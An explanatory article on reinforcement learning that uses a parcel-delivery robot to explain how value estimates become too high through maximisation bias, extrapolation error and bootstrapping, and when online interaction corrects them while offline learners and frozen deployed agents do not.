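# Correction of overestimated values through online interaction, and its absence in frozen deployed agents

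## Value estimates and three ways of using experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward that is high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. The agent tries actions in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or a real street, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, without being given the right answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) applies the same few ideas to drones that relay network traffic and to language models that reason.

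Many of these agents estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and take the action with the highest estimate. Some of these estimates are wrong, and whether the agent corrects them depends on how it gets its experience and whether it still learns from it.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to customers' doors. Its state is the information it receives about its situation, which includes the junction where it stands and perhaps its battery charge and the time of day. Its actions are the choices available in that state, here the streets it could take next. After each action, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The robot loses one point for every minute on the road and gains 20 points when it hands over the parcel. One trip from depot to door is an episode.

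A policy is the rule or network that selects an action for each state. It can be deterministic (at the market square, always take the lane) or assign probabilities to actions (take the lane half the time and the ring road half the time).

The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the whole trip, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the discount favours the quicker route. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. At γ = 0.95, it effectively looks about 20 steps ahead.

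From the depot, the robot can take the high street to the market square in four minutes. From the square, it can reach the customer in three minutes by a lane or six by the ring road. γ is 0.9 for each street. Taking the lane from the square is worth 20 − 3 = 17 points, and taking the ring road is worth 20 − 6 = 14. If the robot's policy is to take the lane, setting out along the high street is worth −4 + 0.9 × 17 = 11.3 points.

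Two functions give such numbers. Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the expected total from state s when the policy also chooses the first action, so it is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Both depend on the policy. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its action at the square, V(square) drops from 17 to 15.5, and the value of the high street drops to 9.95 as a result, although the high street is no slower.

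The agent does not know these true values, so it learns to predict them. The predictions are called value estimates, or Q-values. If the agent has good estimates for the best policy, it can act simply by choosing the available action with the highest estimate.

### Learning one estimate from another

One way to learn the value of the high street is to drive the whole trip, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989, does not wait that long. After a single action a in state s, the agent knows the reward r and the next state s′. It forms the target

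r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the robot's estimate for the high street is 10. It drives to the square and receives a reward of −4. Its estimates there are 17 for the lane and 14 for the ring road, so the target is −4 + 0.9 × 17 = 11.3. With a step size of one half, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.65 before the robot has delivered the parcel.

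Training one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. In the robot's target, the −4 was observed on the street, while the 17 is a prediction about a lane that the robot has not driven on this trip. Bootstrapping makes learning quick, and it makes learning possible in tasks that have no natural end, where a final total never arrives. It also passes errors from one estimate to another. If the robot had the lane at 22 instead of 17, the target for the high street would be 15.8, which is 4.5 points too high, even though the drive along the high street went as usual. Only the last step of an episode has a target made of reward alone, and every earlier estimate depends on the one after it.

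Q-learning provably converges to the true values of the best policy when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and every pair must keep receiving updates, so the robot cannot permanently rule out a street after one bad morning.

### Networks, memory and exploration

A table works for a town with ten junctions, but it is impractical for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions, or for a robot that steers by camera and will hardly ever receive the same image twice. Modern agents therefore use function approximation, in which a neural network takes the state (and often the action) as input and outputs the value estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its outputs closer to the targets.

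A network uses the same weights for every street, so an update for one street also shifts the estimates for others. The reason to use a network is that experience on a few thousand streets can then inform the estimate for a similar one. A network also gives an estimate for every input, even those it never met in training. Suppose the robot has never taken a canal path that leaves the depot. A table would hold only its starting value for the path, while a network might put out 14, more than the 11.3 of the high street. That estimate could be about right if the path is like other paths, or it could be badly off, which is called an extrapolation error. The output of a plain value network doesn't show whether an estimate is based on a thousand trips or none.

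The proof that Q-learning converges with tables does not extend to neural networks. Murphy warns that Q-learning may diverge under function approximation, so that its estimates never settle. But Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that large networks generally do converge in practice. Many implementations aid convergence by computing the target from an older copy of the network, refreshed every thousand updates or so, which keeps the target from shifting with each update.

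Most such agents also have a replay buffer, which stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent adds new transitions as it acts, discards the oldest when the buffer is full, and trains on batches drawn from the whole buffer. So the robot learns this afternoon from trips it made last week under a policy it has since abandoned. Q-learning permits this because the high street takes four minutes no matter who chose it or why. Methods that can learn from the actions of a different policy are called off-policy, and the policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy.

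A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, may never find out that a lower-rated street is faster. Exploration means sometimes taking another action to learn about it. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the top-rated action otherwise. Boltzmann exploration gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. Murphy compares the two schemes for a choice between two actions, with ε set to 0.1. When the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, ε-greedy takes the higher-rated action 95% of the time and Boltzmann exploration takes it 55% of the time. When they are 9 and 1, ε-greedy still takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration almost never takes it.

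The canal path, at an estimated 14, needs no exploration scheme. A greedy robot will take it tomorrow morning.

### Actors and critics

In Q-learning, the policy is implicit in the value estimates, and the agent chooses the action with the largest one. This becomes awkward when there are too many actions to compare, as with a robot that sets a steering angle and a speed and so has infinitely many. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how actor-critic methods divide the work between an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates their value.

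In the off-policy version Levine and colleagues describe, training alternates between the critic and the actor. The critic learns from transitions in the replay buffer, using the same target as Q-learning except that the next action a′ is one the actor would choose rather than the one with the highest estimate. Training then updates the actor's weights to favour actions to which the critic assigns high values. An error in the critic therefore affects the agent's behaviour through the actor.

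Once training stops, the robot needs only the actor to choose its actions, so its operators can deploy it without the critic. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor, so after deployment it still uses its value estimates to choose an action at every junction. Some methods, such as the early algorithm REINFORCE, train a policy directly on the rewards that followed its actions and need no value estimates at any stage.

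### Three regimes

The generic Q-learning procedure of Levine and colleagues is a loop with two phases. In the first, the agent acts for S steps and puts the transitions into the buffer. In the second, it makes G updates to its network. In classic Q-learning, S and G are both 1, so the agent updates once after every step. An agent is an online learner if both are above zero, because it acts in its environment and updates itself from the results.

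A learner is offline when its buffer is filled beforehand with a fixed dataset and S is set to zero. The robot's network might train on a year of logs from human couriers, without any robot going out to test what it has learned. Offline learning appeals to hospitals because they have plentiful records of past treatments and don't want to try a half-trained policy on patients. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes offline learning as learning from a fixed dataset alone, with the finished policy interacting with the environment only when its performance is measured.

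"Offline" is a narrower term than "off-policy". An ordinary Q-learning agent with a replay buffer is off-policy because it learns from old data, but it is also online because it keeps collecting new data. Older papers often call the offline case "batch reinforcement learning". Both the tutorial and the thesis avoid that term because an agent can also learn in batches and collect more data between them.

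If G is zero and S is unchanged, the agent keeps acting and receiving the consequences of its actions as new states, but the weights of the network that turns states and memory into actions stay fixed. This is a frozen agent. Its memory of the current trip, if it has one, may still change from moment to moment.

| | Acts and sees results | Updates from data |
|---|---|---|
| Online learner | Yes | Yes |
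| Offline learner | No | Yes |
| Frozen agent | Yes | No |

The rows are phases, and one robot can pass through all three. It might learn first from the couriers' logs, then from some weeks of its own driving, and then go to customers with its weights fixed. "Frozen" describes how an agent runs after deployment, not how its developers trained it. Two robots at the same depot can both be frozen even though one learned by driving and the other from logs. The one that learned by driving has probably tried the canal path if its estimates ever favoured it, while the other's logs include the path only if a courier happened to take it. Their weights will reflect this difference for as long as they stay fixed.

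In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the notes to a Stanford course, Liu separates the first two rows by what happens to mistakes. An online learner that acts on a bad estimate can collect the data that correct it, but an offline learner cannot. A frozen agent encounters the results of its mistakes, as an online learner does, but its estimates stay uncorrected, as an offline learner's do. Does it therefore have the same uncorrected errors seen in offline reinforcement learning when it enters unfamiliar states, those unlike anything in its training data?

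## How value estimates come to be too high

Value estimates can be too high for different reasons, which accounts of offline learning often do not distinguish. Maximisation bias arises when an agent picks the highest of several noisy estimates, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Extrapolation error arises when a network estimates the value of states or actions that its training data cover poorly or not at all, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. Bootstrapping then spreads both kinds of error to other estimates, even for states that the data cover well.

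### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose the parcel robot reaches a junction with ten streets, all truly worth 0 points. Its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average, so the robot overrates the best-looking street by about that much. The average excess is about 0.56 points with two streets and 0.85 with three. It grows in proportion to the errors, so if their standard deviation were 5 points, the highest of ten estimates would be about 7.7 points too high on average.

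A simpler kind of error makes the reason easier to see. Suppose two streets are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is too high, and the robot picks a street with such an estimate. The picked estimate is therefore one point too high three quarters of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time, for an average of half a point too high. This excess depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If both estimates were always wrong in the same direction, the picked estimate would be too high only half the time, and the average excess would be zero.

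The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler worked through these cases in 2006 and named the effect the optimizer's curse. They had business decisions in mind, such as how to develop an oil field. A company that pays for unbiased valuations of ten projects and chooses the highest should expect that project to bring in less than its valuation. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Write v(i) for the true value of option i and e(i) for its estimate. Let p be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

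e(p) − v(p) ≥ e(p) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than p's. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last term is zero on average, so the other two average zero or more. The first term is the disappointment of an agent that acts on the highest estimate. The middle term is the error Q-learning makes when its target uses the highest estimate as the value of the best next action.

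These two errors are equal if all the options are equally good, but otherwise they differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with standard normal errors as before, the highest estimate is about 1.22 on average. The best option is worth 1, so a target built on the highest estimate is 0.22 too high (before discounting). An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate picks the best one only 73% of the time and gets 0.68 on average, 0.54 less than its estimate. The 2006 paper put this disappointment at 0.22, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed the figure to 0.54 after a reader found an error. If neighbouring options differ by 3 instead of 1, the agent chooses correctly 98% of the time and its disappointment falls to 0.07.

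### Maximisation bias in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning had run into the same effect thirteen years earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know why Q-learning so often failed once a neural network replaced the table, even when the network was capable of representing good values. They modelled the network's errors as random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. If n actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by

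c = ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

on average, and the target is too high by γc. With five actions, c is two thirds of ε. This is the worst case, and it is common in navigation, where several slightly different movements lead to places of about equal merit. In games with only a few good moves, the bias should be closer to zero.

Even a small bias can ruin a policy when the discount factor is close to 1. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, true values rise by only about 5% a step along the route to the goal at γ = 0.95. An overestimate larger than that difference can put two neighbouring states in the wrong order and send the robot the wrong way. If every update along the route is too high by the maximum amount, Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.95 for c = 0.05.

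In one test, a simulated robot earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision, so no true value could be above 1. One network often overestimated values by 10 or more. The method that worked best on the task stopped learning when the discount factor γ reached 0.98.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random rewards are enough to cause large overestimates, even when the values are stored in an ordinary table instead of a network. Q-learning with a table is proven to converge, but only in the limit of endless updates, and its estimates can be far too high before then. Van Hasselt linked the bias to Smith and Winkler's work and to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

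That paper's remedy is to keep two tables and train them on separate experiences. One table selects the next action that looks best, and the other supplies its value. The second table's errors are independent of the first's, so they are no more likely to be positive for the selected action than for any other. But the result can be too low. In the example with options worth −1, 0 and 1, the true value of the selected option averages 0.68, and so would the second table's estimate of it, although the best option is worth 1.

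It remained unclear whether this bias mattered for large neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network that learns Atari video games from the screen image. They first proved a more general result about the bias. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero but are not all zero. If C is the average squared error, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least a third of a point. The errors need not be independent or random. The result doesn't cover an error that raises all the estimates equally, but such an error doesn't change which action the agent prefers.

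They then measured the overestimates by comparing DQN's average value estimate with the discounted reward that the trained agent actually collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so large that the graphs needed a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its values were slightly too high.

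Double DQN, a variant of DQN, adapts the idea of two tables. The current network selects the next action, and the older copy that DQN already keeps for computing targets estimates that action's value. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Since the two algorithms differed only in how they computed targets, the gain is good evidence that the overestimates had been harming DQN's play.

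Double DQN reduced the bias without removing it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that it still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all but Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN uses an older copy of the network as its second estimator, which is a poor check because the copy has much the same errors as the network itself. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value estimators on different batches of data, each supplying the values for the other's targets. This reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and gave higher scores than Double DQN in 47.

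Making the two estimators more independent lowered the estimates further but did not keep improving play. Two estimators that shared most of one network beat Double DQN by 31% on the paper's summary score, while two entirely separate networks, which often gave estimates that were too low, beat it by 23%. So the amount of overestimation does not reliably predict how well an agent plays, although overestimation does harm play in extreme cases such as Asterix.

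### Extrapolation error

Estimates can also be wrong without noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by fitting one curve for each of ten actions to exact true values at a handful of states. In any given state, all ten actions had the same true value, but each curve was fitted to a different set of states, so the curves disagreed between the sampled points. The highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve matched every sampled value exactly but was further from the true values in between.

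The gaps in a fixed dataset can be much wider than that. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the resulting problem extrapolation error. They define it as the error in off-policy value learning caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit. It enters an update when the target needs the value of an action a′ in the next state s′, and the dataset contains that pair rarely or never. They attribute it to three related causes.

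One cause of overestimation is missing data, such as when the logs don't include a canal path. Without enough similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Another cause, called model bias, affects actions whose results vary by chance. Suppose a lift bridge blocks the road on one crossing in ten, and the logs contain only two crossings. If the bridge was down both times, the learner trains as though it were always down and overestimates the value of that route; if it was up both times, the learner underestimates it. A learner would need unlimited data to get the frequencies exactly right, whereas one recorded crossing would be enough if the same action always had the same result.

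The last cause is training mismatch, which can occur even when the data are sufficient. Training minimises the average error over the dataset, so common transitions count for more than rare ones. With 5,000 trips along the high street and 20 along the lane, the network may fit the high street closely and the lane badly, which is a problem if the policy prefers the lane. Giving the 20 trips more weight can help, but reweighting does nothing for a street with no trips in the dataset.

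*Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses much the same definition. It applies to any agent that learns from stored experience, including one that is still collecting more.

Kim and Lee also argue that the direction in which an action departs from the data matters as well as the distance. Suppose the couriers always slowed down for sharp turns. The logs would then contain sharp turns and high speeds, but never both together. A slightly sharper turn at a slightly lower speed follows this pattern, so the network's estimate for it is probably sound. A sharp turn at full speed breaks the pattern, and in their analysis the error grows fastest for departures of this kind.

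Fujimoto and colleagues state that extrapolation error is "not necessarily positively biased". The canal path, which the network values at 14, might really be worth 5 or 20. The bias towards high estimates comes from choosing the maximum. If the path is really worth 5, the robot still prefers it to the high street at 11.3, and the false 14 also goes into the target for any street that leads to the depot. If the network had wrongly valued the path at 3, the robot would ignore it, and the 3 wouldn't go into any target. The low estimate could still make the robot miss a good route, but it wouldn't raise any other estimate.

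Extrapolation error produces large overestimates and underestimates, and maximisation selects the overestimates. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* that even if the errors average zero, the bias of the maximum grows with their variance, which is likely to be far greater for actions that the data barely cover. The highest estimate is then likely to belong to one of those actions. Actor-critic methods compute no maximum but have the same problem, because the actor learns to favour actions that the critic rates highly.

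### How bootstrapping spreads an error

A small example shows how an error in the value of an unseen action reaches a state that the data cover well. State s0 has one action, which gives no reward and leads to state s1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In s1, the data contain one action, which is worth 1, and the network estimates its value correctly. A second action in s1 never appears in the data. It is worth 0, but the network estimates its value at 10.

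The best action in s1 is worth 1, so the correct target for s0 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The learner uses the highest estimate, 10, and gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Even if the dataset contains a thousand accurately recorded transitions from s0 to s1, every one produces a target of 9. A state that leads to s0 without reward then gets a target of 8.1 instead of 0.81. The agent can reach s0 using only familiar actions.

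If the network instead errs by the same amount in the other direction and estimates the unseen action at −10, the highest estimate in s1 is 1 and the target for s0 is 0.9, so the error does not affect the target. If +10 and −10 were equally likely, the estimate for the unseen action would be right on average, but the average target for s0 would be 4.95.

Bootstrapping can also spread an underestimate. If the unseen action were really worth 5 and the network estimated it at −10, the target for s0 would be 0.9 instead of 4.5. But this target is too low only because the learner has missed a good option, and the error can be no larger than what that option would have added. An overestimate has no such limit, because the false value can be as high as the network can output.

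Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this process as a recursion. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the size of the total error after k rounds of Q-learning, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value under the best policy. Let δₖ(s, a) be the error that round k adds, which is the distance between the new estimate and the target it should have matched. Then

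ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and E averages over the possible next states s′. The total error for a pair is at most the new error plus the discounted error of the worst action in the next state. In the example, the network fits s0 perfectly, so its new error is 0. The unseen action in s1 has an error of 10, so the bound for s0 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The actual error there is 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.

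Training makes δ small for the pairs in the dataset. It never compares the estimates for other pairs with a target, so Kumar and colleagues expect δ to be high for them. The maximum in the recursion includes these unseen actions, so their errors enter the bound for every pair that leads to them.

If each round of the recursion added an error of at most d everywhere, the total error could approach d + γd + γ²d + ... = d / (1 − γ), which is 10d at γ = 0.9 and 100d at γ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues' bound on how much worse the resulting policy performs has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, which contributes a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and as Kim and Lee point out, such bounds become very loose as γ approaches 1. They show that large errors are possible in long tasks, but not that they occur.

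Kumar and colleagues looked directly for the spread of errors in a small grid world. The task was to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the policy that had collected the data mostly travelled to the bottom right. They ran ordinary Q-learning on these data, mapped the errors, and saw large errors move from the poorly covered squares into the well-covered ones.

They also trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The agent's total rewards were negative, while its value estimates were large and positive. Adding more recordings did not close the gap, although it should have helped if the problem were ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises too few examples. More recordings of the same expert add little information about actions the expert never takes, and the training targets use the value estimates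 for those actions.

In a network with shared weights, an overestimate can also feed back and increase itself, which Fakoor and colleagues call a vicious cycle. In the example, training raises the estimate for s0 from 0.9 towards 9. The same weights help to determine the estimate for the unseen action in s1, so that may rise too, and no data correct it. Suppose it rises by half a point for every point that s0 gains. The next target for s0 is then about 12.6, and the estimates eventually settle at about 15.6 for s0 and 17.4 for the unseen action. If the unseen action rose by 1.2 points for every point at s0, each round would add more than the last and the estimates would grow without limit. In Fakoor and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary actor-critic learner's estimates exploded in this way, and its policy performed badly.

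*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still explains overestimation in offline learning this way. Its method, like many others for offline learning, steers the targets away from actions with uncertain values.

Some overestimates don't affect what an agent does. Fakoor and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every action's estimate in a state leaves the agent's preference unchanged. An overestimate also has no effect if the overrated action still ranks below one that the data cover. If the canal path were worth 2 and the network put it at 10, the estimate would be 8 points too high, but the robot would still take the high street at 11.3.

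## How acting on an overestimate corrects it, and when it does not

An agent self-corrects when it acts on an overestimate, receives less than predicted, and lowers the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback and defines it for a contextual bandit, a task in which every episode lasts one step. The agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and starts again in a state that its action did not affect.

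With no later steps to count, the true value of an action, Q*(s, a), is just its reward. In round k of training, the agent reduces the average error

E[ |Qₖ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ]

where the average runs over the states that the task presents and the actions that the agent's current policy takes there. If a greedy agent's highest estimate is too high, the agent observes the true reward of that very action, and training pulls the estimate towards it. Kumar and colleagues compare this to training a model on hard negatives, the examples it is most likely to get wrong. A bandit learner collects its own hard negatives by acting.

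### A choice among three actions

Suppose an agent can take three actions in a state, A, B and C, each with a fixed reward. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each action, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway to the reward (a step size of 1/2).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Estimate at the start | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
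| After one try of B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After two tries of B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

After B twice gives less reward than estimated, its estimate falls below A's. The agent then takes A, receives the expected reward of 1, and keeps taking A. The estimate for B stays 0.75 too high because the agent no longer takes B.

A much larger overestimate would take only a few more tries to correct, since each try halves it. Starting from 100, B's estimate would drop below A's after seven tries. The step size matters more, because at 0.1 the agent would need 11 tries to bring B's estimate from 3 to below 1.

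Suppose a learner has the same starting estimates, but its dataset contains only A. Every record shows a reward of 1, which matches the estimate for A, and the data contains no information about B. The learner will continue to prefer B however long it trains, and its policy will earn 0 every time. A frozen agent with these estimates would also choose B every time. It would receive rewards of 0, but its estimate for B would remain at 3.

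The parcel robot corrects its estimate for the canal path in a similar way. That estimate is 14, but suppose the path leads straight to the customer's door and is really worth 5. One trip with a step size of 1/2 lowers the estimate to 9.5. This is below the high street's 11.3, so the robot goes back to the high street the next morning, after only one slow delivery.

### Why underestimates survive

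The greedy agent never tries action C, the best of the three, so it keeps earning 1 when it could earn 2.

Such an agent may never try C, even though C is better, if another action is good enough that its estimate stays above C's. If A were worth only 0.4, four more tries would bring the estimates of both A and B below 0.5. The agent would then try C, and a single try would raise C's estimate to 1.25.

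Exploration solves this problem with little loss of reward. Under ε-greedy with ε at 0.1, the agent has a 1 in 30 chance of taking C at each step, and after trying C once, it prefers C. In a common textbook test of 2,000 random ten-action bandit problems, a purely greedy learner found the best action in only about a third. In the others, its first tries of the best action had gone badly and it never tried that action again.

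Researchers who study organisations call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses the effect to explain why people and firms seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked will drop some good options after a bad start. The resulting bias is strongest against risky options, whose early results vary widely, and novel ones, which may look worse at first than they are.

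Slower learning gives some protection against abandoning a good option after one bad result. Suppose C's rewards did vary, and the agent correctly estimated C at 2, but then one unlucky try gave a reward of −1. With a step size of 1/2, the estimate would fall to 0.5 and the agent would abandon C. With a step size of 0.1, it would fall only to 1.7 and the agent would keep choosing C. But with the smaller step size, the agent needs 11 tries to give up B. Denrell and March also found that protecting a learner from rejecting good options too early makes it more likely to persist with poor ones.

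The bias can appear even if the agent does not avoid an option completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If their mean is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all the payoffs. Ten more draws shrink a first mean of +1 to 1/6 on average, while one more draw shrinks a first mean of −1 only to −2/3. Over all possible first means, the final estimate is on average 0.14 too low, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. The bias fades as the number of draws grows.

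The same pattern occurs in bandit algorithms. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average observed reward of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if two conditions hold. A higher average must never make the learner less likely to choose an option, and when the learner passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Greedy and ε-greedy choice meet both conditions.

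This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, which makes the highest estimate too high, as one of Nie and colleagues' examples shows. Two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 0.5. The learner tries each option once and gives a third try to the one that did better, or to the first if they tied. Each option's average is then 0.4375 in expectation, which is too low, but the higher of the two averages is 0.6875 in expectation, which is too high. The learner would act on the higher average, and further tries would bring it down while the lower average stayed the same.

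Low estimates can be more common than high ones even among learners who weigh the evidence correctly. Denrell considers Bayesian learners, who start out knowing how option values are distributed and allow for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are right on average. But if the values and payoffs follow normal distributions, and a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, most of these learners end up with a belief below the average value of the options. A minority with beliefs well above that average balance them out.

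### Optimism as a method

If acting removes overestimates and leaves underestimates, it makes sense to set uncertain estimates too high rather than too low. Many exploration methods do this, an approach called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the estimates for the three actions all start at 4, which is more than any of them is worth, the greedy agent tries A twice and B once, receives less than its estimate each time, and then takes C from then on.

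At each step, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each option's estimated value and choose the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more often, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries. A poor option can therefore look attractive for a while, but each try reduces both its bonus and the uncertainty that justified it. The bonus grows slowly while an option goes untried, so the agent eventually returns to a good option that had unlucky early results.

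In a simulation by Nie and colleagues, a UCB algorithm soon had an accurate average for the best of three options, while a greedy learner's average for it stayed too low. UCB's averages for the other two options were still too low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) found all three averages too low after 200 tries under both UCB and Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

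Optimism works only when the learner can try an action and learn from the result. An offline learner that added a bonus to the values of poorly known actions would make its worst overestimates larger, so offline methods tend to subtract a penalty instead. Optimism can be unsafe even for an online learner, because it might try an action whose effects can't be undone.

### When the target contains another estimate

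In a bandit, the target is the reward itself. With bootstrapped targets, a visit to an overrated state need not reduce its error.

In the earlier case, the robot estimates the lane's value at 22 instead of 17. Suppose its estimate for the high street has already risen to the resulting target of 15.8. The next trip along the high street leaves that estimate unchanged because it already equals the target. The robot then drives down the lane, earns 17, and lowers its estimate for the lane to 19.5. The high street's estimate begins to fall only on the second trip, to about 14.7, and reaches 13.55 after the third. On a route of ten streets, the first street's estimate would not begin to recover from an error at the last street until the tenth trip.

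Here the correction happens late. The robot always drives the lane after the high street, and a table stores a separate estimate for each. Kumar and colleagues argue that with a neural network the correction may not happen, even though the agent is online and free to try anything. Their summary on Robohub, *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), calls this finding "somewhat counterintuitive".

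They illustrate it with a small tree of seven states: a root, two states below it and four leaves. In each non-leaf state, one action leads left and the other right. At a leaf, either action ends the episode with a reward. All information about rewards therefore enters at the leaves and must reach the root through bootstrapped targets.

Every episode passes through the root but reaches only one of the four leaves. If the agent chose at random, a third of its data would come from the root and a twelfth from each leaf. In a tree with ten levels, a tenth would come from the root and 1/5,120 from each of the 512 leaves. Training that follows these frequencies updates the root most often, although its targets are the last to become correct, and each leaf least often, although its targets are correct from the start.

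With separate estimates, this would only slow learning. But the network in the example treats several states as alike, so an update to one changes the others in its group. When the agent updates the root towards a wrong target, it also shifts the estimate for some leaf that was right before. That error then makes the target for the state above the leaf wrong. The agent updates the root in every episode but seldom returns to that leaf to correct it. If training starts with the leaves and works upwards, the same network learns the right values within a few rounds.

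The parcel robot could have a mild form of this problem. Suppose its network gives the same estimate to the canal path, worth 5, and a towpath across town, worth 14. Training settles on the average of the two values, weighted by how often each occurs in the buffer. If canal trips make up a tenth of these records, the estimate is 13.1, and the robot still prefers the canal to the high street at 11.3. It gives up the canal only when canal trips exceed 30% of the records. By then, correcting the choice at the depot has made the towpath estimate, which used to be right, 2.7 points too low.

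### Evidence for the objection

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens outside a constructed tree, using small grid worlds whose true values they could compute. They gave the learner every possible transition, so it could not fail for lack of exploration, and varied only how much weight each transition received. They then measured the average distance between the estimated and true values over the states and actions that the current policy visits.

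One comparison tested whether errors grew most in the states that the policy visited most. When the learner trained on true values, as in a bandit, errors tended to shrink in the most visited states until about round 25, when training had converged. After that, the correlation between visits and error growth hovered around zero. When the learner used bootstrapped targets, errors tended to grow in the most visited states for long stretches.

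The consequences differed between tasks. With data from the latest policy alone, the error fell fast at first and then settled well above zero, even though the network could represent the true values. A replay buffer made this outcome less common, but training was still unstable, and a policy that had nearly reached the best possible score could get worse again. When rewards were rare, the learner made little progress.

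These results are a serious problem for the claim that acting always corrects errors. They are less direct evidence about overestimates, because the measure counts underestimates and overestimates alike.

The same caution applies to the paper's main theorem. It concerns a family of trees with H levels, about 2ᴴ states and two actions per state. One action at one leaf earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. According to the theorem, Q-learning on data from its own policy or from a replay buffer needs at least a constant times γ⁻ᴴ rounds to reach the true values, if it reaches them at all. In each round, the learner fits its estimates to the new targets as closely as its features allow, and those features can represent the true values almost perfectly.

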